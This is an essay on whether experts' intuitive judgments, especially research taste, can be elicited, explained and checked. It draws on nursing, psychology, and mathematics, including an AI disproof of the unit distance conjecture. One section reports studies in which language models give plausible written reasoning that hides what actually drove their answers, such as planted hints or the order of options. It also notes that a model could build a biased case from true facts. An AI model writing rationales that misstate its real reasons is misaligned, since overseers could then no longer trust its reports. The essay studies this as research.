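Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the nurses could not at first explain how they knew. When the interviewers took them through specific cases, they described a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

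This is good evidence that an expert's failure to explain a judgment can be temporary. What the nurses knew was "not yet said", in the sense described earlier, although they might have sincerely believed that nobody could say it. The interviews are weaker evidence that the cues are accurate. Nurses asked for memorable cases will tend to recall babies who fell ill, and a cue is useful only if it is less common among babies who stay well.

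Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, studied another condition that nurses need to catch early, a bowel infection that can kill part of the bowel and perforate it. It affects 1% to 7.7% of babies admitted to neonatal intensive care in the United States, and 20% to 40% of them die. The early signs are subtle and easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. Some mean little on their own but suggest trouble when they occur together.

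A calculation with invented rates shows how this can happen. Suppose 4% of the babies in a unit have the disease, and a certain sign appears in 60% of the babies who have it and 20% of those who don't. A baby with that sign has the disease with probability

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.6}{0.04 \times 0.6 + 0.96 \times 0.2} \approx 0.11.$$

Now suppose a baby has three different signs, each with the same rates. If the signs occur independently of one another, both among babies with the disease and among those without it, the probability becomes

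$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.6^3}{0.04 \times 0.6^3 + 0.96 \times 0.2^3} \approx 0.53.$$

A nurse could be right to call a doctor when a baby shows three signs together, even if each sign alone usually means nothing. Asking her about one sign at a time would make her judgment look baseless. An interview about a particular baby avoids this because it keeps the signs together.

A debate over project B could go wrong in the same way. The opponent could show that equal gaps are common in faulty equipment, then that errors often persist after recalibration, and win both points without showing that the two together are common. The head could follow the arithmetic that combines the two cues, but she would need someone to tell her the rates and whether the cues are independent.

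### Teaching what the interviews find

Researchers can test an elicited cue by teaching it to people who lack the skill and seeing whether they improve. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) combined the results of studies that tested training based on cognitive task analysis. Trainees in these programs scored higher than trainees whose material was chosen in other ways, with a Hedges's $g$ of 0.871. This means the difference between the groups' average scores was 0.871 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a normal curve, the average trainee in the better group would outscore about 81% of the other group. The size of the benefit varied greatly with the interview method and the training context, and few controlled studies existed.

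Research on surgical training suggests why the interviews help. Richard Clark, an educational psychologist, and colleagues found that surgeons who described a procedure unaided left out steps and decisions that interviews could recover. The surgeons had performed the procedure so often that they no longer noticed everything they did.

Chick sexing is often cited as a skill that nobody can explain. Hatcheries want to separate male chicks from females soon after they hatch, when the two look almost identical, and professionals traditionally learned to do this through long practice with corrections. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) showed novices photographs of the relevant part of the chick's body. The novices did only slightly better than chance at first, but about as well as professionals after brief instructions on where to look and what shape to look for.

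The novices had not learned the whole job, which also involves handling live chicks quickly. But they had learned from a short explanation much of the visual judgment that had seemed to require years of practice. Chick sexing may be unusually easy to explain, because the judgment depends largely on one feature that stays the same from year to year. Recognizing a promising anomaly may depend on many features, and which ones matter may change as the field does.

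Biederman and Shiffrar could also mark every answer right or wrong, because each chick is either male or female. A laboratory could test part of research taste in a similar way by giving one group of students the senior researcher's list of cues, giving another group nothing, and asking both which old anomalies had turned out to be equipment faults. If the first group did better, the list would contain some of the researcher's skill. The laboratory could not use this method to test judgments about which anomalies were worth two years of work unless it knew which ones were.

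### What supervisors say about ideas

Some researchers have recently begun interviewing other researchers about how they judge ideas. For *DeepInstructor*, Pei, Guo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 computer science faculty members who had each advised students for at least five years. In sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, they described how they judge a new idea, recalled one strong idea and one weak one, and discussed the past experience they draw on.

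Novelty, significance and feasibility came up consistently as criteria. When supervisors explained why an idea was weak, they usually pointed to feasibility problems, such as unrealistic assumptions. Many also relied on lessons of the form "Method X usually fails when data are sparse". These lessons are more useful to an outsider than the criteria, because the outsider can look up how past attempts with method X went.

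However, the interviews are weak evidence that supervisors think in these terms. Pei and colleagues report that the supervisors mentioned the three criteria spontaneously, but the written question offered novelty, significance and feasibility as examples. Another question gave "Method X often fails under condition Y" as an example of a useful answer. Apart from the questions about a strong and a weak idea, supervisors were mostly asked for generalities, and they were never asked to go back through a decision step by step. A critical decision interview might have revealed that a supervisor rejected the weak idea for a reason outside the three criteria.

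Pei and colleagues then used a language model to collect similar lessons from 58,607 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Their system looks up the lessons relevant to a new idea, writes a comment on each criterion, and turns each comment into a score out of 10. They compared several AI models with and without the lessons on 147 ideas that experts had scored.

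The stored lessons helped most with novelty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the models, came within one point of the experts' novelty score 38% of the time on its own and 65% with the lessons. For significance, the figures were 4% and 21%, the latter being the best result of any system. Models working alone tended to call almost every idea significant. Reviewers' past remarks corrected some of this, but Pei and colleagues still describe assessing significance as an open problem.

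Significance is also what the head most needs help judging in project B. She can use a general lesson about a method to predict that a project will fail, but not to judge how much the field would gain if it succeeded. These scores may understate what reviewers know, since they write to explain a decision about one paper and may not spell out why its question matters.

### Criteria learned from comments

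The comments experts leave in their ordinary work may reveal criteria they would not think to mention in an interview. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) tried to turn such comments into a rubric, a written list of criteria. A language model drafts the rubric from a reviewer's past comments, then uses it to predict what the reviewer said about other passages. Another model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the real comment. The system then revises the rubric to fix the mismatches and repeats the process for ten rounds.

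Across nine tasks, the average score on new documents rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.93 with the final one. But for seven of the tasks, a language model had written the comments from existing criteria, so there was already a rubric to recover. On research proposals, where a human reviewer had written the comments, the score rose only from 3.00 to 3.42. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.57 among the five runs without a rubric, so it could easily be noise.

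The rubric for research proposals is more informative than its score. Its nine items cover problems such as claims without citations, an informal tone, research questions that are too broad, methods that lack detail, and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. None addresses whether the research question is worth answering. The reviewer may still have had a view on this. The proposals came from a collection meant for assessing academic writing, and each comment had to attach to a particular passage, so a reviewer who found a whole topic dull might have had nowhere to say so.

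A laboratory that collected its senior researcher's comments on colleagues' drafts would have the same problem. It would learn a lot about how the researcher wants projects written up, but not much about which projects the researcher would have chosen.

### Scientists who wrote the criteria themselves

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists for the criteria directly. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what each follow-up would have to achieve to succeed. An AI system expanded these short descriptions into detailed instructions and rubrics, which the scientists corrected line by line, making 112 edits.

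The edits added much that the first descriptions had left out. One scientist, for example, added that two models must have exactly the same training data before they are compared. Most specialists would find this obvious, which may be why nobody wrote it down until they saw a draft without it. Showing experts a flawed draft can therefore work much like asking them what a novice would get wrong.

Nine AI agents then attempted all 15 follow-ups, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. To check the rubrics, Lee and colleagues collected the scientists' criticisms of AI-written papers without telling them which agent had written each one. They counted how many of the criticisms the rubrics covered, and how often an AI grader using the rubrics agreed with the scientist on those points.

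| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Addressed by the rubric | Addressed, with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near the scientific quality or impact of your own paper? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The grader matched the scientists on every point about the goal, but on fewer than half of the points about quality and impact. The scientists wrote the conditions before seeing any of the papers, so the rubrics captured a good deal of what they wanted. But no paper met all the conditions, so the study could not show whether a paper that did would have satisfied the scientists.

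Some of the missed criticisms were easy to state. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The rubric covered this, but the grader gave the paper a good mark because it compared its method with many others. The scientist and the grader agreed that the paper made these comparisons but disagreed about whether they explained anything. The criterion was legible in that anyone could understand it, but applying it still took judgment.

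The rubrics also apply only after the scientists have made the most important choice, which is deciding which follow-ups are worth pursuing. They describe how to carry out those follow-ups well. Likewise, a rubric for project B could list the controls and measurements that a good study of the anomaly needs without explaining why anyone should study it.

### Cues without outcomes

These recent studies all measure agreement with people. Pei and colleagues compared scores with experts' scores, Yoshida and colleagues compared comments with a reviewer's, and Lee and colleagues compared verdicts with those of the scientists who had set the conditions. If the experts share a mistaken idea of what makes research promising, a rubric that agrees with them will contain the same mistake. Nurses can share a mistaken idea too, but they will eventually learn of it from babies' later test results.

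The head could check some of the researcher's cues in the same way. Suppose the laboratory has records of 40 old anomalies and knows the cause of each. Equal gaps appeared in 16 of them. A real effect caused 12 of those 16 and six of the other 24. The chance of a real effect is then 75% with equal gaps and 25% without them. A debater for B could present these figures, and a debater for A could ask whether the laboratory had recorded every anomaly or only the interesting ones.

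No similar table exists for judging whether an effect is worth two years of work, because each researcher finishes so few research directions. Pooling outcomes across researchers would help, since 100 people with two finished directions each would supply 200. But researchers interviewed now would already know how their work ended, and they might remember the cues that fit the ending.

A laboratory could avoid this by interviewing researchers before it funds a direction and keeping their answers until the results come in years later. As with early signs of success, it could test the cues they described only if it also funded a few directions that lacked them.

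## Whether stated reasons are the reasons that produced the judgment

People often explain their choices fluently but wrongly. In an interview, the senior researcher might sincerely cite cues that had nothing to do with the preference for project B, giving the head of the laboratory a false account of a judgment that may still be sound. Asking for an explanation may also change the judgment before the head of the laboratory hears it, because people sometimes judge worse after putting their reasons into words.

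### Explanations that miss the cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. Others may really have thought the right-most pair felt better, without knowing that its position had contributed to that impression.

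An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier is closer to research because it involved solving a problem. People had to take hold of two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier wandered past and set one cord swinging. The person then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea came with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the useful one, and all of them credited the useless one.

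Polanyi had said that we know more than we can tell. Nisbett and Wilson added that "we sometimes tell more than we can know". They concluded that people asked to explain a choice work out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than remembering how they made it.

If they are right, an outsider should be able to guess people's explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had participants read a job application and rate the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and asked participants how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed what effect such details would have.

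| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants explained their ratings of intelligence accurately, but outsiders explained them just as accurately, presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. Each correlation covers only five details, so the low ones are imprecise. Critics who reanalysed the data with different statistical tests reported clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasons.

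The laboratory head could make the same comparison with outsiders by describing project B in a paragraph to people from other fields and asking them to guess why a researcher might like it. If their guesses match the reasons the researcher gave, she could have thought of those reasons herself. The neonatal nurses' reports look better by this standard, since outsiders could hardly have guessed cues that were missing from the medical literature.

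### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking study compares groups, so it can't show that any particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

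Participants noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%, and in at most 26% if we include those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Some gave reasons that could not have been behind the original choice, such as liking a woman's dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling, which was a trace of the real reason. Raters who did not know which faces had been switched found the explanations for switched and unswitched faces equally detailed, emotional and confident.

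Politeness is a possible explanation, but Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment counted against it. The low stakes are harder to dismiss, because a researcher who has thought about B for months would notice being given the budget for A. But a listener could not tell the false explanations from the others by how they sounded, and that probably applies to researchers too. The head should therefore not treat a detailed, confident account of the preference for B as a sign that it is accurate.

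### What language models write down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. They can test this by changing one detail of a question and asking it again. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on models' reasoning, describes experiments in which models changed their answers when the options in a multiple-choice question were reordered. The models then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the order, much like the people who chose the right-most stockings.

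Experimenters have also planted an answer in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one example, a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The written solution looked like ordinary working, but an analysis of the model's internal computation showed that the model had worked backwards from 4, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to that answer.

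Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses one comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than other models, though that comparison used only one kind of hint. Other researchers found that models were often unfaithful on ordinary questions without planted hints.

Whether a model's stated reasons produced its judgment seems to depend partly on whether it needed to write them out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model could not reach the answer without it, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model probably needs written steps to multiply two long numbers. It could choose between projects A and B without writing anything, so its written case for B may explain a choice it had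 already made. The more a judgment resembles intuition, the less reason there is to expect the writing to reveal its causes.

### Judgments that change when people explain them

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams from a larger set that trained tasters had ranked. The five ranged from the best to nearly the worst. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The students' ratings correlated 0.55 with the trained tasters' ranking among those who had not analysed the jams, and 0.11 among those who had.

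Wilson and Schooler think this happened because the students based their ratings on qualities that were easy to name, such as chunkiness. In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Analysing reasons again lowered agreement with expert opinion, and so did rating every course on every attribute, which seems to have made the courses look more alike. A reviewer who scores ten projects on importance, tractability and novelty might likewise end up with ten similar totals.

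The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raise several doubts about the jam experiment in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from one of their books. Students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, perhaps because they wanted to look consistent. The procedure should have reduced that pressure. In Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's video demonstration, the experimenter throws the reasons away and a second experimenter, who does not know which group a student is in, collects anonymous ratings. Newell and Shanks also point out that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have relied on faded memories. Five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more, but that sample is too small to be conclusive.

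Disagreeing with experts is not always a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that reflection might make a preference better informed, although they think it can also do damage. The standard in the jam study came from trained tasters, who are used to describing what they taste, so the experiment is better evidence about novices who try to explain a preference than about experts.

Schooler had found a related effect on memory, which he called verbal overshadowing. People watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who then wrote a description of the robber were about 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up. *Registered replication report* (Alogna et al., 2014) reports two rounds of replications. By mistake, the first round had participants write the description straight after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes before the line-up. The 31 laboratories in that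 round found a deficit of only 4%. Zwaan (2014), who took part, notes that every replication in the round found a smaller effect than the 22% in the original experiment with a similar order. In the second round, 22 laboratories put the crossword before the description, as Schooler had in his best-known version, and found a deficit of 16%.

Verbal overshadowing replicated, but the effect is smaller than Schooler first reported and depends heavily on timing. In the second round, participants described the robber later and also had no break before the line-up, so the comparison can't show which change hurt identification. There is much less evidence for the jam result.

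Expertise may offer some protection. In a 1996 study by Joseph Melcher and Schooler, describing a wine made intermediate tasters worse at recognising it later, and experts were less affected. One explanation is that intermediate tasters can perceive differences they have no words for, while experts have also learned the words. If the same applies to research, describing a judgment would be most likely to impair it a few years into a field, when researchers can tell anomalies apart but have little practice in saying how they differ. But this was a single study, and it tested recognition, whereas choosing between A and B requires evaluation.

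The researcher does not have to remember what the errors in B looked like, because the plots are still on file. The risk from the jam study remains, but the head can easily reduce it by having the researcher write down a verdict on both projects before anyone asks for reasons. If the verdict changes during the explanation, the head will have both versions and can ask what changed it, since a newly remembered fact is a better reason to change a verdict than a newly found phrase.

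### Causes and merits

These findings suggest an argument against using debate to assess research taste. Experts' stated reasons are often not the causes of their judgments, and the judge of a debate sees only the stated reasons. The judge therefore evaluates only the expert's account of the judgment.

The obvious reply is that a debate is supposed to test whether the reasons are good, regardless of how they arose. The chess player who justifies an attack only after choosing it can still give a sound reason for it. If the researcher says that the errors in B persisted after recalibration, the head can check whether they did, and whether that makes a real effect more likely. She does not need to know whether the researcher was thinking of this when the preference formed.

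This reply is right about the reasons, but it leaves out the researcher's reliability. A good track record is evidence that the process that produced the researcher's verdicts is reliable. If the researcher cannot report that process and offers a plausible substitute, the substitute may not be as reliable.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all anomalies come from real effects. The researcher correctly identifies 80% of the real effects and mistakes 20% of the equipment faults for real ones. When asked why, the researcher says that the errors survived recalibration. That is true of 60% of real effects and 50% of faults, and it plays no part in the verdicts. Now the debater for A shows that the errors did not survive recalibration after all. Given the researcher's favourable verdict, the chance that the effect is real is still

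$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.76.$$

| What the head takes into account | Chance of a real effect |
|---|---|
| The researcher's verdict alone | 80% |
| The verdict, with the stated reason refuted | 76% |
| The stated reason alone, if it is true | 55% |
| The stated reason alone, if it is false | 44% |

A head who believed that the verdict rested on the stated reason would throw out both and fall back to 44%. She would make the opposite mistake by trusting the same reason when a debater used it to defend another anomaly, one the researcher had never examined. The reason would sound just as good, but the probability that the effect was real would be only 55%.

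Whether a stated reason produced the judgment therefore matters, because it determines how much less to trust the expert if that reason turns out to be wrong. The head can test this as Nisbett and Bellows did, by varying the detail and seeing whether the verdict changes. If the researcher reaches the same verdicts on old anomalies after someone removes the recalibration results from the files, those results probably weren't the cause. A laboratory can run this test far more easily on an AI system, because it can give the same choice to a fresh copy hundreds of times, while a researcher will remember the first answer.

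The rejoinder is also limited because it assumes a reliable process. Researchers may well have one for telling real effects from faults, but few could show that they have one for telling which effects are worth two years of work. Without proof of reliability on that second question, the head may as well judge the stated reasons on their merits.

She should still ask what the reasons leave out. A model that favours B because its training happened to reward proposals about anomalies could defend B using only true and relevant facts. Checking each fact would not expose the bias, because it would lie in the model's choice of facts. In a debate, the opposing system has an incentive to supply the missing facts, if they can be stated.

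## Mathematicians' intuition beyond what they can prove

A mathematician can hold a strong opinion about a statement for decades before anyone proves or refutes it. A proof or refutation gives a clearer answer than most laboratory results, which faulty equipment can distort, so mathematics is a good place to test expert judgment. But mathematicians choose a problem and an approach before they have a proof, and the proof doesn't settle whether they chose well. They have become good at explaining why they believe a statement, but are much less good at explaining why they expect an approach to work.

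### Sudden ideas and trained intuition

Henri Poincaré gave the best-known account of mathematical intuition in 1908. He had spent weeks on a new class of functions and then went on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto a bus, he suddenly realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once and checked the result when he got home. In his view, the unconscious mind forms many combinations of ideas, and only the few that appeal to a mathematician's sense of elegance reach consciousness. He admitted that this sense is fallible. Some sudden ideas proved false when checked, and these would usually have been elegant if true.

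Jacques Hadamard collected similar reports from other mathematicians and scientists for a book he published in 1945. Albert Einstein told him that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Like any list of discoveries, such accounts leave out most of the hunches that failed.

The mathematician Terence Tao says that training changes intuition. *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013) summarises his three stages. Students begin by reasoning informally, then learn to prove everything, and ideally reach a "post-rigorous" stage in which they rely on intuition again but can back it up with a proof. In *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs*, Tao writes that the point of rigour is to destroy bad intuition while clarifying good intuition. He advises mathematicians to test their intuitions by asking themselves dumb questions or relearning their field. Such tests provide the kind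 of clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought experts need, at least for judging which statements are true. Passing on the trained intuition is harder. *A tale of two rigours*, an essay on LessWrong, complains that universities pair students with mentors and hope the students absorb something from them.

How much a mathematician can pass on also depends on the audience. William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), observed that one specialist can often explain a new theorem to another in minutes. A talk to other people in the subfield takes an hour, and they need hours or days to read the 15- or 20-page written version. Specialists already share most of the background that the explanation depends on, and an outsider may not get that background from the paper at all.

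Early in his career, Thurston quickly solved several open problems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and other mathematicians began to leave the field. He came to think that his papers had given people answers when they wanted his way of thinking. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) uses the story to argue that mathematicians choose problems partly because they expect a "contact of minds" with an audience. If so, the judgment that a problem is worth solving is partly about other mathematicians, and no proof could confirm that part.

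### Reasons for believing an unproved statement

George Pólya tried to write down how mathematicians reason before they have a proof. His *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) includes these patterns:

- If A implies B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible.
- The gain is larger if B seemed unlikely without A.
- If A resembles B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible.
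- If B would have implied A, and B turns out to be false, A becomes less credible.

Probability theory supports the first two. When A implies B,

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Suppose a mathematician gives A a 10% chance of being true. Confirming a consequence of A that already had an 80% chance raises this to 12.5%, while confirming one that had a 20% chance raises it to 50%. Pólya thought that the patterns determine whether a belief should become stronger or weaker, but not by how much. Two mathematicians could therefore agree on every pattern and still disagree about how much to believe A.

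Some arguments do give numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and the reasons for believing it are easy to follow for a single number, such as 1,000. There are 500 ways to split 1,000 into two positive whole numbers, ignoring their order. Near a large number $n$, about one number in $\ln n$ is prime. If both parts of each split had a one in $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ chance of being prime, independently of each other, the expected number of prime pairs would be

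$$\frac{500}{(\ln 1000)^2} \approx 10.5.$$

This is too low, because smaller numbers are prime more often. Giving each number its own chance produces

$$\int_2^{500} \frac{dt}{\ln t \,\ln(1000-t)} \approx 15.2.$$

The two parts of a split also aren't independent. If one part is odd, so is the other, so both avoid being multiples of 2 in half of all splits, where independence would predict a quarter. That doubles the estimate. With 3, the link works the other way. Since 1,000 leaves a remainder of 1, both parts avoid being multiples of 3 in only a third of splits, against a predicted four ninths, and the estimate falls by a quarter. With 5, it rises by a quarter. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood worked out the combined correction for all primes in the 1920s. For 1,000 it is

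$$2 \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{5}{4} \times \tfrac{35}{36} \times \dots \approx 1.76.$$

| What the estimate takes into account | Prime pairs that add up to 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The same chance of being prime for every number | 10 |
| A higher chance for smaller numbers | 15 |
| Links between the two parts | 27 |
| Actual count, from 3 + 997 to 491 + 509 | 28 |

Someone who knows what a prime is can follow this argument and check it by counting. It also explains why mathematicians expect no exceptions among larger numbers. Even the crudest estimate gives about 2,600 pairs for one million, and the expected count grows for larger numbers. The argument isn't a proof, because some unknown link between primes could leave an even number without a pair.

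Many heuristic arguments in mathematics have this form. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions one that Erdős and Ulam gave in 1971 for Fermat's last theorem, long before anyone proved it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether a single procedure could handle all such arguments. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments, and return a best guess. It would treat quantities as independent until an argument showed a link between them, then revise its guess.

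They left it as an open problem whether any such estimator can accept the good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. The Goldbach example suggests one difficulty. Using only true facts, someone could raise the estimate from 15 to 38 by mentioning only the corrections for 2 and 5, or lower it to 11 by mentioning only the correction for 3. A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

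### Patterns that broke down

Mathematicians have also believed false statements because every case they checked was favourable. The function

$$\mathrm{li}(x) = \int_0^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}$$

closely approximates the number of primes up to $x$, which mathematicians write as $\pi(x)$. (The integral skips over the point $t=1$, where the fraction is infinite.) There are 168 primes below 1,000, and the function gives about 178. Below one million there are 78,498, and it gives about 78,628. Every count that anyone had made came out below the estimate. Littlewood nevertheless proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often, and the reversals that mathematicians have since located involve numbers with more than 300 digits.

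Pólya made a similar mistake. In 1919 he noticed that, however far he counted up from 2, at least half of the numbers had an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. He suggested that this might always hold, but it first fails at 906,150,257. Bayes' theorem explains why millions of favourable cases were such weak evidence. Each case would have come out the same way whether the pattern always held or failed only much later, so it was nearly certain in advance and could hardly raise the probability of the conjecture.

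The Mertens conjecture is more informative because a heuristic argument counted against it. The conjecture concerns a running total over the positive whole numbers. Numbers divisible by a square greater than 1 are skipped. Each remaining number adds 1 to the total if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture was that, for every $n$ above 1, the total for the numbers from 1 to $n$ stays between $-\sqrt{n}$ and $\sqrt{n}$. Every computed total did. But if the additions and subtractions behaved like coin tosses, the total would eventually go beyond $\sqrt{n}$, and would do so repeatedly. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985, so the heuristic argument had been a better guide than the computed cases.

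Failing to find anything better can also mislead people. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, Tao describes the problem of turning a needle of length 1 around on a table while sweeping out as little area as possible. Spinning it about its centre sweeps out an area of $\pi/4$, and a manoeuvre like a three-point turn sweeps out $\pi/8$. For a while people thought this was the smallest possible area, but Abram Besicovitch showed that it can be as small as one likes.

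### Publishing before proving

When mathematicians rely on intuition in print, readers have to decide how far to trust them. In the decades around 1900, the Italian school of algebraic geometry classified a large family of surfaces, often using geometric insight where they lacked a proof. Mathematicians have since confirmed most of the classification. But later work in the same style, especially by Francesco Severi, included false claims, and readers could not tell which results were reliable. Oscar Zariski and André Weil eventually helped rebuild the subject on new foundations.

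Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn cited the Italian school as a warning in their 1993 article *Theoretical Mathematics*. They accepted that speculation is valuable but wanted authors to label it and a large share of the credit to go to whoever supplied the proof. One of their examples was Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces, which they called "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints" (quoted in *Mathematical Illustration*, 2026). They thought announcing a theorem without proving it could discourage others from proving it, because they would get little credit.

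Thurston's 1994 essay, written in response, objected to placing mathematicians on a single scale from speculation to rigour, and asked instead how they advance human understanding. He noted that experts quickly came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised the essay but said that he had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising" and the need for proofs in the written record.

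Wiles's proof supports both sides. The experts missed a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor took until 1994 to repair, but were right that the ideas would work. Thurston was describing what specialists can convey to one another. Jaffe and Quinn were more concerned with students and people in other fields, who, like the judge of a debate, cannot tell an insight from a mistake stated with equal confidence.

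### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid so that points lie one unit apart in many directions. On a grid of whole numbers, each point has others at a distance of $\sqrt{5}$ in 8 directions, $\sqrt{65}$ in 16 and $\sqrt{1105}$ in 32. Each new prime factor of a suitable kind under the square root (5, then 13, then 17) doubles the number of directions. The rescaled grid gives about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$, and the term $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

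Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. He and eight colleagues verified a simplified version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Most of them also discussed why people had missed the proof.

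The experts could say why they had believed the conjecture. Nobody had improved on Erdős's grid in almost 80 years, and mathematicians had shown that the conjecture holds in some sense for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Timothy Gowers adds a reason that follows Pólya's first pattern. The unit distance conjecture implies a version of another Erdős conjecture, about how many different distances $n$ points must produce, and Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved that version. Gowers therefore thought it likely that someone would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture too.

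An outsider can understand all three reasons and see their weaknesses. Thomas Bloom thinks that most people had tried to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it, so the long wait for a counterexample was weaker evidence than it seemed. The results about other distances also showed that those distances behave rather differently from the ordinary one, which was a reason for caution. And if the conjecture about different distances already had a 90% chance of being true, proving it should have raised a 70% belief in the unit distance conjecture only to about 78%. A debater arguing against the conjecture in April 2026 could have made each of these points, but they would have justified only less confidence in the conjecture, not a belief that it was false.

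### Why nobody took the route that worked

Erdős's grid has a natural generalisation. Its points correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a+bi$ with $a$ and $b$ whole and $i$ the square root of $-1$. There are many richer number systems of this kind, called number fields, each with a degree that measures its complexity. Sawin explains that the obvious plan is to fix one number field and take more and more points from it. A calculation shows that this gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever field is chosen, so the results give no reason to think the choice matters. The model instead limited the size of the numbers and used fields of ever higher degree, in which a single prime splits into more and more factors. It then projected the points back onto the plane.

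Jacob Tsimerman had come close. At a colleague's suggestion, he had looked for a counterexample using many number fields whose degrees stayed below a limit. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out and makes it hard to keep any guiding intuition. Here he describes his taste in approaches and gives a reason for it, but an outsider couldn't check how often such attempts fail or how much this one resembled those that did.

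In a debate about whether to pursue the idea, the sceptic could have presented Sawin's calculation, which correctly shows that the plan has no advantage over a fixed number field and which any number theorist could check. The supporter could have replied only that the calculation doesn't cover fields of growing degree, which might behave differently. A judge who preferred the more precise argument would probably have rejected the route that worked.

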